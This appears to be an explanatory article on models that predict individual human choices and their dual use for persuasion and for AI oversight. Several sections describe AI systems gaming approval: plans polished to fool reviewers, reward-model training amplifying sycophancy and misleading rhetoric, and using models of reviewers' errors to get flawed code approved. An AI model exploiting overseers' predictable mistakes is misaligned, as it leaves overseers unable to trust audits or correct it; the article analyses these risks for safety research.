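# Dual use of AI models that predict individual human choices

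## What models of individual choice are and how they are used

Psychologists, economists and marketers have long built models of how people choose. Most cover one kind of decision, such as a gamble or a purchase, and describe people in general. In the past few years, researchers have used large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to try to predict what one particular person will choose, answer or approve in almost any situation that can be described in words. Such predictions have uses in psychology, product design and public health. A company can also use them to work out which of ten messages is most likely to persuade a particular customer, and an organisation could use them to work out which mistakes a particular employee will make when checking an AI system's work. It is unclear whether a good predictor of one person's choices mainly helps those who want to influence that person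 or those who want human oversight of AI to work.

A choice predictor is a model that takes data about a person and a description of a situation, and estimates the probability that the person will choose each option. This probability is written P(choice | person, situation), where the bar means "given". The data may be sparse (age, sex, region) or detailed (a two-hour interview, years of purchases). The situation may be a survey question, a price, an advertisement or a piece of code awaiting approval.

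The output is a probability because people are inconsistent. Someone may answer the same question differently two weeks later, which limits how accurate any model can be. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling and usually estimate it by asking the same people the same questions twice. Some systems return a single answer, but running them many times or prompting them for a percentage gives something close to a probability.

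### One person or the average person

A model can accurately predict how many people will make a choice without being able to predict which people will make it. Suppose 600 of a firm's 1,000 customers will accept an offer. A model that gives every customer a 60% chance predicts the total correctly but does not distinguish between customers. A second model that gives half the customers a 95% chance and the other half a 25% chance predicts the same total, but the firm can also use it to decide whom to call.

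Some published systems model specific individuals and others model groups, often under similar names. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) separates digital twins, each of which mimics one specific individual, from synthetic respondents, which represent a segment of the population, such as physicians or young gamers. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built simulated respondents from real people's survey histories. They found that the histories helped match the spread of answers across the population, but prediction of individuals remained limited. A model may also predict each person fairly well and still understate how much people differ.

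A sensible test of any choice predictor compares it with a simple baseline that predicts the most common answer for everyone. A model that cannot beat this baseline has not shown that it captures anything about the individual, even if its replies seem lifelike.

### Three ways to build a choice predictor

The first method is to fine-tune a language model on records of human decisions, which means continuing its training on this narrower set of data. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, the best-known example. Centaur is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model whose weights Meta has published. The fine-tuning data, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 psychological experiments, all transcribed into plain text. In one experiment, participants send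 spaceships to foreign planets in search of treasure. The transcript gives the instructions, then the options, the participant's choice and the result for each round.

Centaur takes in such a transcript up to a choice and returns a probability for each possible next choice. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) write the target as P(C<sub>t+1</sub> | I, S<sub>1:t+1</sub>, F<sub>1:t</sub>, C<sub>1:t</sub>), the probability of the next choice given the instructions, the stimuli up to and including the current one, the feedback on earlier rounds and the participant's earlier choices. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the participant's actual choice. If the participant pressed the left key, the penalty is about 0.22 if the model gave that key 80% and about 1.61 if it gave it 20%. Binz and colleagues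 counted this penalty only on the human responses, so getting better at completing the instruction text did not reduce it.

Psych-101 contains little about participants' age, personality or circumstances, so on the first round Centaur can only treat a new participant as a typical one. By the fiftieth round, it can use that person's 49 earlier choices. Oh and Gobet tested whether models of this kind merely continue a participant's pattern of key presses, which would make them useless for predicting how someone reacts to a new message. Using their own, smaller models, they blanked out the content of the stimuli and feedback but left the choices in place. The models lost 75.7% of what they had gained from training and fell below chance, so choice history alone does not explain their performance, at least within the kinds of experiment they were trained on.

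A digital twin is a choice predictor that stands in for one named or recorded person. It needs no new training, and the usual method is to put that person's history into a language model's prompt with an instruction to answer as they would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a study they have since revised with newer models. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, asking fixed questions about their lives and views and following up on the answers, which produced 6,491 words per person on average. The participants then filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. For each participant, the researchers put the interview, the survey answers or both into the prompt of Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial model from Anthropic,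 together with up to four new questions. The model then predicted that participant's answers.

The researchers first have to remove the target questions from the prompt, or the model could copy the reply. Even then, the rest of the transcript sometimes reveals the answer. Park and colleagues describe a participant who mentions being enrolled in school, which lets the model infer that the participant probably has no supervisor at work.

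This method does not train the model to predict this person's choices, or people's choices in general. The twin relies on the language model's existing knowledge of people and on the history in the prompt, so its accuracy depends heavily on what the history contains and how it is laid out. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) introduced the standard public dataset, which covers 2,058 Americans who answered 500 questions over four waves, taking an average of 2.42 hours per person. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) uses the same data to test whether organizing each person's answers improves prediction over the raw transcript. It sorts the answers into three profiles, covering the person's background, how they make decisions, and what they value.

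Prompting and fine-tuning can be combined. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned an open-weights model (one that anyone can download, run and alter) on some participants' interviews and answers, then used it to predict other participants' answers.

Chiron, which Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, released from Peking University in November 2026, combines prediction with the measurement of traits. It takes in a person's records, which can be questionnaire answers, essays, social-media posts or past choices. The model condenses them into one long vector of numbers, the "person representation". A small added component turns this vector into scores on 109 psychological traits and attitudes, among them conscientiousness, anxiety and self-esteem. The language model itself then predicts the person's answers to new questions. Ye and colleagues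 trained all of it together on a weighted sum of three penalties:

L = L<sub>pred</sub> + 8 L<sub>meas</sub> + L<sub>pop</sub>

L<sub>pred</sub>, like Centaur's penalty, is larger when the model gives a lower probability to the answer a person actually gave, which the researchers held back. This part used 1,073,073 decisions, some of them constructed from blogs. A program extracted statements about a blogger's habits, hid a quarter of them and turned each hidden statement into a multiple-choice question. L<sub>meas</sub> is the squared difference between the model's trait scores and reference scores. L<sub>pop</sub> trains the model to reproduce the spread of responses across a group of people, rather than only the most common response. For each condition of an experiment, the model trains on many different answers to the same prompt.

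In one example, Ye and colleagues edited a set of personal notes, replacing three disorderly habits, in scheduling, money and work, with orderly ones. Chiron's conscientiousness score for the writer rose from −0.33 to 0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its predicted rating of the job task "maintain employee records" also rose, from 2.26 to 4.35 out of 5, though the notes never mentioned such work. The trait scores help explain why Chiron predicts a certain choice, which is an advantage over Centaur. They also form a compact psychological profile of someone who may never have filled in a questionnaire.

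Much of Chiron's training material is synthetic, however. Another language model wrote 25,000 first-person stories for the trait scores. The respondents behind L<sub>pop</sub> are also virtual. Language models generated their initial answers, and the researchers edited these until the averages and spreads matched published human results. This ties Chiron to real experiments only at the group level.

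### Reward models

AI companies have been using a relative of the choice predictor for years, for a different purpose. To train a chatbot from human feedback, a developer has people compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each output a score r such that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>)

If A scores 1 point higher than the other reply, the predicted chance that the rater picks A is 73%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher, using the reward model in place of raters, who could never read millions of replies.

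A reward model therefore predicts human approval. It usually pools ratings from many people, so it describes an average rater. Ye and colleagues point out that pooling favours majority tastes over those of minorities and individuals. More important for oversight, raters may approve of answers that are wrong. If they tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, then the more accurately a reward model predicts their approval, the more reliably it will score the wrong answer higher, and training will push the chatbot towards that answer.

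Most digital twins run on commercial chatbots, so this kind of training affects them too. Ye and colleagues argue that it rewards replies that annotators find helpful and socially desirable, which prepares models poorly to imitate people who would not reply that way. Oh and Gobet built their predictors on models without this training, citing evidence that it makes models match human behaviour less closely.

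### The same prediction, used to steer and to oversee

A seller can use a choice predictor to decide which message to send a shopper. If the predictor estimates a 62% chance that the shopper will buy after message A and a 48% chance after message B, the seller sends A. A language model can write hundreds of variants, and the predictor can score them all before the shopper receives any. The seller wants the message m that maximizes P(purchase | shopper, m).

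This is steering, which means choosing what a person sees or receives so that they make the choice the steerer wants. Steering isn't always manipulation, which works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. Message A may just be clearer. But the search ranks messages only by predicted purchases, so a misleading message with a prediction of 70% would rank above both.

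The seller's profit depends on the 14-point gap and hardly at all on the 62%. A model that accurately predicts who will buy can still be bad at predicting what would change their minds. If A works better than B on everybody, the seller can find that out with an ordinary trial on a random sample, without modelling anyone. Modelling individuals increases the seller's profit only if some shoppers respond better to B and the model can identify them.

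Suppose a company's AI system writes software, and employees review the code before it runs. Each reviewer is an overseer, a person who judges an AI system's output by rating it, reviewing it or approving its actions. The company has an overseer error model, which predicts where an overseer's verdict will differ from the correct one. For code with a certain kind of flaw, the model predicts an 80% chance that a particular reviewer will approve it. The correct verdict is to reject it, so the company sends such code to a second reviewer. If the second reviewer would miss the flaw 30% of the time, and the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, the flawed code has a 24% chance of getting past both.

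A seller who uses a model of individual choice to steer a customer needs only a forecast and a goal. A company that uses one to oversee its code reviewers also needs a way to establish the correct verdict on the code. If it could do that for every piece of code, it would not need the reviewers. It would probably have to plant known flaws, record which ones each reviewer misses, and hope that the pattern carries over to new code.

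The 80% figure is just as useful to a saboteur, who would choose this reviewer to get flawed code approved. The danger also exists without a saboteur, since training that rewards an AI system for winning approval will favour code whose flaws the reviewers tend to miss.

### Who builds and buys them

Much of the published work comes from universities and research institutes. The Helmholtz Center in Munich led the work on Centaur, and the University of Michigan has its own model, Be.FM. Sang (2025) introduces Be.FM with the example of a self-driving car that must judge whether a pedestrian is about to cross, one of many uses that involve neither persuasion nor oversight.

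Building a basic version takes little computing power. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur in about five days on a single high-end graphics processor. Oh and Gobet trained each of their models in 3 to 49 hours on one such chip. Versions with about a hundredth of Centaur's parameters could match it on new participants in familiar experiments, though larger models were clearly better on unfamiliar experiments. Ye and colleagues have put Chiron's weights, code and data online.

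Data about people costs more. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. But many companies already own comparable data. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points to market-research firms' panels and to the customer databases, loyalty schemes and repeat surveys that ordinary businesses run, and identifies twins built from such records as a gap in published research.

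Companies in the commercial market mostly sell simulated customers. The most prominent is Simile, of Palo Alto, whose founders include Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, three of the researchers behind the interview study. Park and colleagues state that the study's data were collected before the company existed and that the consent terms allow only academic use. Dina (2026) reported in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* that Simile raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after raising $100 million. Simile says it aims to model all eight billion people on earth. The Chinese financial site 中财网 reported in *AI公司Simile五个月估值达20亿美元* (2026) that Simile's investors include the venture arm of CVS Health, the American pharmacy chain, which is also a major customer, and named Aaru as a competitor.

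CVS Health (2026) describes in unusual detail how a buyer uses these twins. The twins draw on 2.9 million responses, given with consent, from more than 400,000 participants. The company tests marketing campaigns, digital products and service designs on the twins before real customers see them. In one project, its staff questioned simulated patients who were not taking their medicine, and the replies pointed to confusion, worry about the timing of refills and past frustrations. A CVS Health white paper also lists pricing and policies as things to test.

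Getting patients to take their pills is steering for a good purpose, and here it is done at the level of groups. The company describes using the twins to choose what to try in the market, with human experts involved throughout. It does not describe sending each patient the message that worked best on that patient's own twin, but a company that could link its twins to its customers could easily start doing so. Simile acknowledges in *Announcing our $100M Series A* that simulators "can help society – or be used to manipulate it", and it promises consent, privacy protection and safeguards against misuse.

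People disagree about whether these models will do more harm or good. Some see a model of a person mainly as a means of manipulating that person, a danger that Ye and colleagues acknowledge in Chiron's case. Others expect the models to benefit oversight more, because a developer who can predict reviewers' mistakes can add checks where those mistakes are likely. Sceptics reply that nobody can yet predict individuals well enough for either purpose. They can cite *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which retested Twin-2K-500 participants on new studies and found that their digital twins largely failed to mimic them.

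## The argument that modelling people makes manipulation easier

In the blog post *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be more dangerous with a good model of people, even if its developers meant well. AGI is a system that could match people at almost any intellectual task. Their argument is more general than the usual worry about models of individual choice, which is that someone such as a seller, a political campaign or a fraudster might misuse them. They asked researchers to put more effort into designs that contain no model of people. The post drew long replies from other AI safety researchers.

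Kumar and Garrabrant use "human model" broadly, for whatever a system learns from what people say they want, what they do and what they approve of. One of their examples is a highly accurate model of people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes. Such a model predicts the choices of the system's overseers. Kumar and Garrabrant treat approval as a stand-in for what people would want on reflection. Approval depends on how much time and information people have, so a system that optimizes for it can produce outcomes its overseers never wanted.

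### Closeness "in design space"

An AI system might do things its operators would object to, such as breaking into secure systems, hiding its activity or manipulating the operators themselves. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a good model of human psychology makes all of these easier, because the system can use it to infer which mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to its actions. They conclude that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space".

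Design space here means the set of all systems that someone could build, arranged so that similar ones lie close together. Kumar and Garrabrant want every design near the intended one to be safe too, because a bug or confusion about what they are doing may lead developers to build something other than what they intended. A system that predicts people accurately is close to designs that exploit those predictions, whereas most designs near a system that only knows about proteins just perform worse on protein problems.

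One commenter called this argument magical thinking. Suppose a data scientist at a police department fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to old case files. It predicts which crimes detectives will solve, so that they can stop wasting time on hopeless cases. Should the department drop the project because the model's design is too similar to that of a system that attempts the perfect crime?

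The regression has no goal and proposes nothing, and no plausible bug would make it plan a burglary. If "close" means that any predictor is likely to turn into a manipulator by accident, the example refutes the claim. The example is less convincing for systems that generate outputs and train on a score. When OpenAI was training its GPT-2 language model on human ratings, a coding error flipped the sign of the reward, so that training favoured the text people would rate lowest. The same error flipped a second term, which kept the text fluent. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else. Nobody was manipulated, but without information about human ratings, the system could not have learned to produce the text people would rate lowest.

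The police example is also weak evidence about deliberate misuse. A burglar who obtained the regression could run several plans through it and pick the burglary detectives were least likely to solve, though the model is too crude to help much. A seller with a good choice predictor can search through messages in the same way. Researchers have already combined a predictor with a goal in laboratory experiments on steering people's choices.

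Garrabrant later settled on another meaning of closeness. In a 2021 debate about the post with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, he explained that he was thinking mainly of whether an overseer can tell two activities apart. He thought that with twenty years of effort, people might learn to check whether a system is thinking about physics or about human beings. But he had no hope that they could check whether a system thinking about its operators means to help or manipulate them. Both activities use the same facts about the operators. A ban on thinking about people at all would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. Garrabrant said that this had become his main reason for avoiding human models and that the 2019 post had left it out. The police example doesn't count against this reason, since anyone can tell a regression on case files from a plan for a robbery.

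### When approval stops being evidence

The most original part of the post is about audits. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AGI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first test it on made-up city data, and it produces plans that look sensible, along with arguments and metrics that support them. The developers must then decide whether these results are enough reason to trust it with the real city.

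Kumar and Garrabrant argue that if a system doesn't model people, a plan it produces that looks good most likely is good. If the system does model people, its plan may look good because it fits the reviewers' judgement, and bad plans that look good may be easier to compose than good ones. They compare this to a student who practises on past papers, whose score gradually becomes a measure of skill at passing tests.

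A hypothetical example shows how much can be lost. Suppose that reviewers approve 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. One system selects for real quality and produces 100 designs, half of them good. Reviewers approve 45 of the 50 good designs and 5 of the 50 bad ones. An approved design therefore has a 90% chance of being good, so the audit has raised the developers' confidence from 50% to 90%.

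Another system has a pool of 1,000 designs, of which only 100 are good, and submits those it predicts reviewers will approve. Reviewers would approve 90 of the good designs and 90 of the 900 bad ones. If the system predicts every verdict correctly, it submits those 180, half of which are good. All of them pass, so the audit leaves the developers' confidence that a submitted design is good at 50%.

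Both systems submit designs of the same average quality, with 1:1 odds that a design is good. For the system that selects for quality, the reviewers' approval multiplies those odds by nine, to 9:1. The approval-seeking system has already selected designs by predicting the reviewers' judgement, which raised the odds from 1:9 in the pool to 1:1 in its submissions. The reviewers' actual approval therefore gives the developers no new information. The developers may count the same judgement twice and believe that an approved design has a 90% chance of being good, when the chance is still 50%.

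Another commenter made a related calculation for safety measures in general. If three measures each prevent 60% of accidents, together they prevent 94% when their failures are independent, but only 60% when they always fail together.

Shah thought that the loss of independence mattered far less than whether the system was well designed to begin with. He also doubted that full independence was possible, because a system could not produce plans that people approve of without some information about what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant admit a similar problem with developers, who will reject strange designs, debug the system and try again until the results look right. That too favours systems that fool the audit. But developers make only a few such corrections, while a system with a model of its reviewers can consult it for every candidate, so the pressure to fool the audit is much stronger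 in that case.

### Imperfect predictions and changeable verdicts

The calculation assumes that the system predicts perfectly and that each design would get the same verdict from any reviewer at any time. Suppose first that the system predicts only 80% of verdicts correctly and that its errors are unrelated to quality. It then submits 308 designs, 74 of them good, and the reviewers approve 144.

| How the system selects designs | Good before the audit | Pass the audit | Good among those that pass |
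|---|---|---|---|
| For real quality | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| For approval, predicting every verdict correctly | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| For approval, predicting 80% of verdicts correctly | 24% | 47% | 50% |
| At random from the pool | 10% | 18% | 50% |

In every row that starts from the poor pool, half the approved designs are good. A better predictor moves the filtering from the audit to the selection without changing that share. So far, modelling the reviewers has only made the audit redundant, which is harmless if the developers know about it.

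Real verdicts vary, however. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines the human ratings that AI companies train on and reports that identical content received ratings across the entire scale. People have little reason to prefer anything when they rate many of the items, such as routine greetings. When verdicts vary, the system can predict only the chance that a design will pass, and the source of the variation matters a great deal.

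If reviewers make mistakes at random 10% of the time, every good design has a 90% chance of approval and every bad one has a 10% chance. A system that picks the designs most likely to be approved then picks only good ones, so predicting approval works as well as predicting quality.

But suppose that 50 of the 900 bad designs are so polished that each has a 95% chance of approval, and that the other 850 each have a 5% chance. Reviewers still approve 10% of bad designs on average. A system that submits the 50 designs most likely to be approved submits only polished bad ones, and about 47 of them pass. If it submits the top 150, it includes all the good designs, and 67% of its submissions are good. Among those that pass the audit, the share is slightly lower, at 65%, because the polished bad designs pass more often than the good ones. The harm comes from reviewers' mistakes that the system can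 predict, and it grows as the system selects more strictly.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, give a formula for the early part of this curve. They take a set of items that several people have rated, shift weight towards those with a high predicted rating, and ask how much the human rating improves:

gain ≈ A√d + Bd

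Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the original mix of items. A is larger when the predictions follow human ratings more closely, and a negative B means that the gain levels off as d increases. With A = 1 and B = −1, the gain is 0.09 points at d = 0.01 and 0.22 at d = 0.10. Using A alone would give 0.32 at d = 0.10. For summaries, translations and stories, forecasts using both terms were more accurate than forecasts using A alone, so a good average correlation between predicted and actual ratings is not enough to predict how much selection will help.

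The formula applies only when selection is weak. It also measures quality by the judgement of other human raters, so a bad design polished enough to fool all of them would count as a success. Choi and colleagues' results therefore offer only limited reassurance to anyone who shares Kumar and Garrabrant's worry.

### Training on predicted approval

Training a chatbot against a reward model puts the approval-seeking system into practice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this training makes a chatbot agree more with users who are wrong. In the paper's idealized version of training, each possible reply's probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to e<sup>βr</sup>, where r is the reply's predicted rating and β is the strength of training. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when the average of e<sup>βr</sup> is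 higher for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. The effect nearly disappears if the model almost never agreed with the error before this training, because there are few agreeing replies to amplify.

To see how often the condition holds, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, the chosen reply agreed with the error more often on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

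Real reward models showed the same pattern as the polished designs. Selecting for predicted approval favoured correct answers on most questions and wrong answers on a large minority, and stronger selection increased both effects. A more accurate model of the raters wouldn't fix this, because it would reproduce their bias. Shapira and colleagues contrast predicted approval with unit tests and proof checkers, which test whether code or a proof is correct. If such a check favours wrong answers, its specification is faulty and can be repaired.

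*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar result for misleading language. After a chatbot was trained on human feedback, evaluators gave their top rating to more than 80% of its replies, an increase of 48%. In the Marketplace benchmark, the same training increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements).

An earlier experiment would be stronger evidence if its results were reliable, because it measured how often human reviewers were fooled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) noticed that people checking programs tended to write only a few simple tests, so they trained a model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, as a rough imitation of those reviewers. Approval of the model's programs rose by 14.3 percentage points with hardly any gain in correctness,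 and the reviewers' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code, which they think made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but Wen and colleagues' figures are no longer good evidence of how large the effect is.

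### Shadow twins

In all these cases, the person being predicted has at least agreed to judge an AI system's output. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, describes "shadow twins", which it defines as models of a person's thinking that someone builds without that person's knowledge or meaningful consent. The builder might use platform logs, purchased data, workplace monitoring, or school and medical records. If these records are sparse, the builder can fill the gaps with data on similar people and still treat the result as a model of that particular person.

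Bonagiri and colleagues argue that people would build shadow twins largely to influence someone. A shadow twin can help its owner set a personalised price, rehearse a persuasive message or choose when to send it. The person being modelled can't correct or contest a twin they have never heard of. Safeguards inside chatbots offer little protection, because an outsider can build the twin from data that already exists elsewhere.

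Bonagiri and colleagues illustrate the dual use with an invented patient, Diego, who is in treatment for depression and anxiety. His clinic builds a model of him from therapy transcripts, prescriptions, sleep data and phone use. Before changing his treatment, his therapist uses the model to test whether a direct message about avoidance would motivate him or deepen his shame. An insurer could use the same model to estimate whether he will keep to his treatment. A platform that knew what shames him could choose the message that best exploits that shame. The model needs no changes for any of these uses, so Bonagiri and colleagues want regulators to treat dual use as the normal case.

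They also deny that such models become safer as they improve. An inaccurate twin may misrepresent Diego to his therapist, but an accurate model of his weaknesses is more useful to anyone who wants to exploit them. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about psychological models for the same reason, except that the exploiter would be the AI system itself rather than the insurer or the platform.

The argument is about opportunity and motive. Bonagiri and colleagues do not measure how well a shadow twin would work, and Diego is hypothetical. But some of the technology exists, since Chiron can already profile people from their social-media posts. Whether such a profile would help someone manipulate the person it describes depends on how accurately it predicts their reactions to different messages, and predicting those reactions is harder than describing their personality.

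### Whether anyone can avoid modelling people

Shah agreed with Garrabrant that predicting people and manipulating them require much the same skills, and that developers should prefer to apply AI to physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. His main objection was that a ban on human models would also ban human oversight of an AI system's reasoning, which he thought could make AI much safer. Overseers have to judge whether the system reasons safely, and a system that trains on those judgements picks up information about the people who make them.

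How much a system learns about people this way depends on its task. Shah guessed that judging a physics system's reasoning as well as its results might give it ten times as much information about people, though he admitted he had made the number up. He guessed an increase of only 1% for a sales system, because selling is already about people. He had not appreciated when the debate began how much information this kind of oversight adds, and he conceded the point to Garrabrant.

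Garrabrant saw danger both in modelling people and in avoiding it. A system given no guidance on how to reason has to find its own way, which may be alien and hard to understand. He wanted work on both dangers, especially the one that others neglected. Shah thought that ordinary human oversight was over a hundred times more likely to succeed than a plan without human models. He said that ignorance of people might keep a system safe while it was only somewhat more capable than they are, but that a far more capable system with its own goals could have reasons to study people and could do so quickly.

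The two disagreed mostly about oversight. Anyone who expects overseers to recognize manipulation will accept some human modelling to get their help. Garrabrant expected overseers to miss it, in which case the information a system gains from them adds risk with little benefit.

Kumar and Garrabrant also list several practical reasons why it is difficult to avoid modelling people. Even a puzzle contains traces of whoever designed it. A transit system is for people, so its designer needs to know something about them. Developers who write a goal out in full, so that the system doesn't have to guess it, usually leave out something they care about. An early commenter on the post generalised this last problem, arguing that every piece of information about what people want rules out some unwanted behaviour, so the most useful systems will have the most of this information and will be able to model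 people whether or not anyone intended it.

### What still applies to language models

Kumar and Garrabrant wanted developers to decide early whether a system would model people. They expected an AI trained in a virtual world to be much less likely to do so than one trained on human text and video. The industry has since built its main products on human text. A language model learns to predict what people write, which depends on what they believe, want and feel, so the advice to leave people out came too late for general-purpose chatbots. The advice is still practical for specialized systems. Shah gave the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

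Some developers now train for the ability that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to keep out of AI systems. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) presents a method that simulates users' mental states and uses the resulting conversations as training data. The stated purpose is to help users better. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved by 33.4 percentage points on a test of following users' preferences and by 13 points on a test of predicting what a person in a story believes. Another, OLMo-3-7B, improved on one test of reasoning about beliefs but got worse on both tasks of a second. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) calls this kind of ability "dual-use" because an AI system needs it both to cooperate with people and to deceive them.

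This has made Garrabrant's point about telling the two apart more pressing. A chatbot has to anticipate what a patient will misunderstand or fear both to explain a diagnosis well and to frighten the patient into buying something. An overseer who treated every sign of user modelling as a warning would therefore also flag good answers.

The audit argument applies wherever developers train a model on predicted approval. It is weaker for a coding model rewarded only for passing unit tests. Such a model still learns a lot about people from its training text, but it gets no reward for fooling a reviewer, so a reviewer's approval remains independent evidence about its code.

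Where training uses approval, developers can keep some reviewers' judgements out of it. In the worked example, a new reviewer's approval would again raise confidence from 50% to 90% if the reviewer had the same error rates and made mistakes independent of those the system has learned to predict. That benefit shrinks if the new reviewer falls for the same polished designs as the others, and it disappears if the system gains access to a model of the new reviewer's mistakes. Kumar and Garrabrant's reasoning therefore implies that, above all, developers should not let the system under review see or train against a model of its overseers' errors.

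## The argument that predicting overseers' errors improves oversight

It is dangerous for the system under review to know how reviewers go wrong, but the same knowledge could help the people who run the review. If reviewers' mistakes follow a pattern, a developer who knows it can add checks where mistakes are likely and save effort elsewhere. If the mistakes were entirely random, the developer could only ask more people and take a vote.

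Taking a majority vote among human raters removes only some of their errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked 475 people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. A majority vote of five equally accurate raters would be right about 90% of the time if their mistakes were independent and equally likely on every sentence. Most of the shortfall probably arose because raters misjudged the same sentences. More votes cannot fix such mistakes, but a developer may be able to predict them.

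### A pull towards the AI's answer

One likely cause of shared mistakes is that overseers often know the AI's answer before they judge it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on people in this position. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer with a probability, questioned a chatbot (GPT-3.5) about it, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot answered three of the four correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

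Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by simply copying the chatbot. They could tell its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, but they moved towards both. On average, the odds they gave to the chatbot's answer rose by a factor of about four and a half when it was right and roughly doubled when it was wrong.

Half of the participants had first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. This made no difference to overall accuracy, though an exploratory analysis found that these participants did better when the chatbot's answer was wrong. The result is a little hard to interpret because in 20 of the 72 conversations where a participant got the right answer despite the chatbot's wrong one, the chatbot had switched to the right answer partway through.

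The second experiment gave overseers more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For every question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. They scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened among later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who found support for any one of GPT-4's claims took it as support for its conclusion.

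Another ten people did the same research without seeing an AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers made people less accurate, but GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so adding 20 minutes of research should have raised accuracy above 75%.

Reviewers who make these mistakes tend to agree with the AI when it is wrong, which makes the mistakes easier to predict. But a model that always predicts agreement will be right about most of the reviewers' good verdicts as well as most of their bad ones. The developer needs a model that predicts which of the AI's mistakes reviewers will accept.

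*EduPanel* (2026) tested how well experts catch an AI system's errors by planting some in its ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of false positives, where the AI reported something that was absent, but only 40% of false negatives, where it missed something. A planted error received a lower agreement score than a correct rating 77% of the time, so a developer could send approvals with low agreement scores to a second expert.

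### Predicting how programmers read code

Reviewers who misread code may approve something they would otherwise have rejected. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested whether Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, could predict how programmers respond to code. They used nine published studies in which people read short programs and did tasks such as working out the output, looking for syntax errors or rating readability. Centaur predicted each answer from the instructions, the code and the participant's earlier answers. The researchers compared Centaur with Llama 3.1, the language model from which Binz and colleagues had built it.

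Centaur averaged 1.63 and Llama 1.85 on the penalty that Binz and colleagues used in training, where lower is better. The size of the difference is easier to judge in one study with only yes-or-no answers, where the typical probability assigned to the participant's actual answer was 63% for Centaur and 54% for Llama, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Across all nine studies, the improvement was small compared with how much the penalties varied from answer to answer.

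Lehmen and colleagues then removed parts of the input to find the source of the improvement. Llama depended more on the participant's earlier answers, while Centaur gained more from the task description and the code. This result, like Oh and Gobet's test, suggests that training on psychology experiments teaches a model more than how to continue a person's pattern of answers.

Three of the nine studies used "atoms of confusion", short code patterns known to mislead readers. These studies come closest to what a model of overseers' errors has to predict. Centaur's advantage over Llama was about as small as its average in one, and too small to distinguish from zero in another. In the third, Llama did slightly better. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that Centaur's training data may not cover the mental processes these patterns involve, and that further training on such tasks might help.

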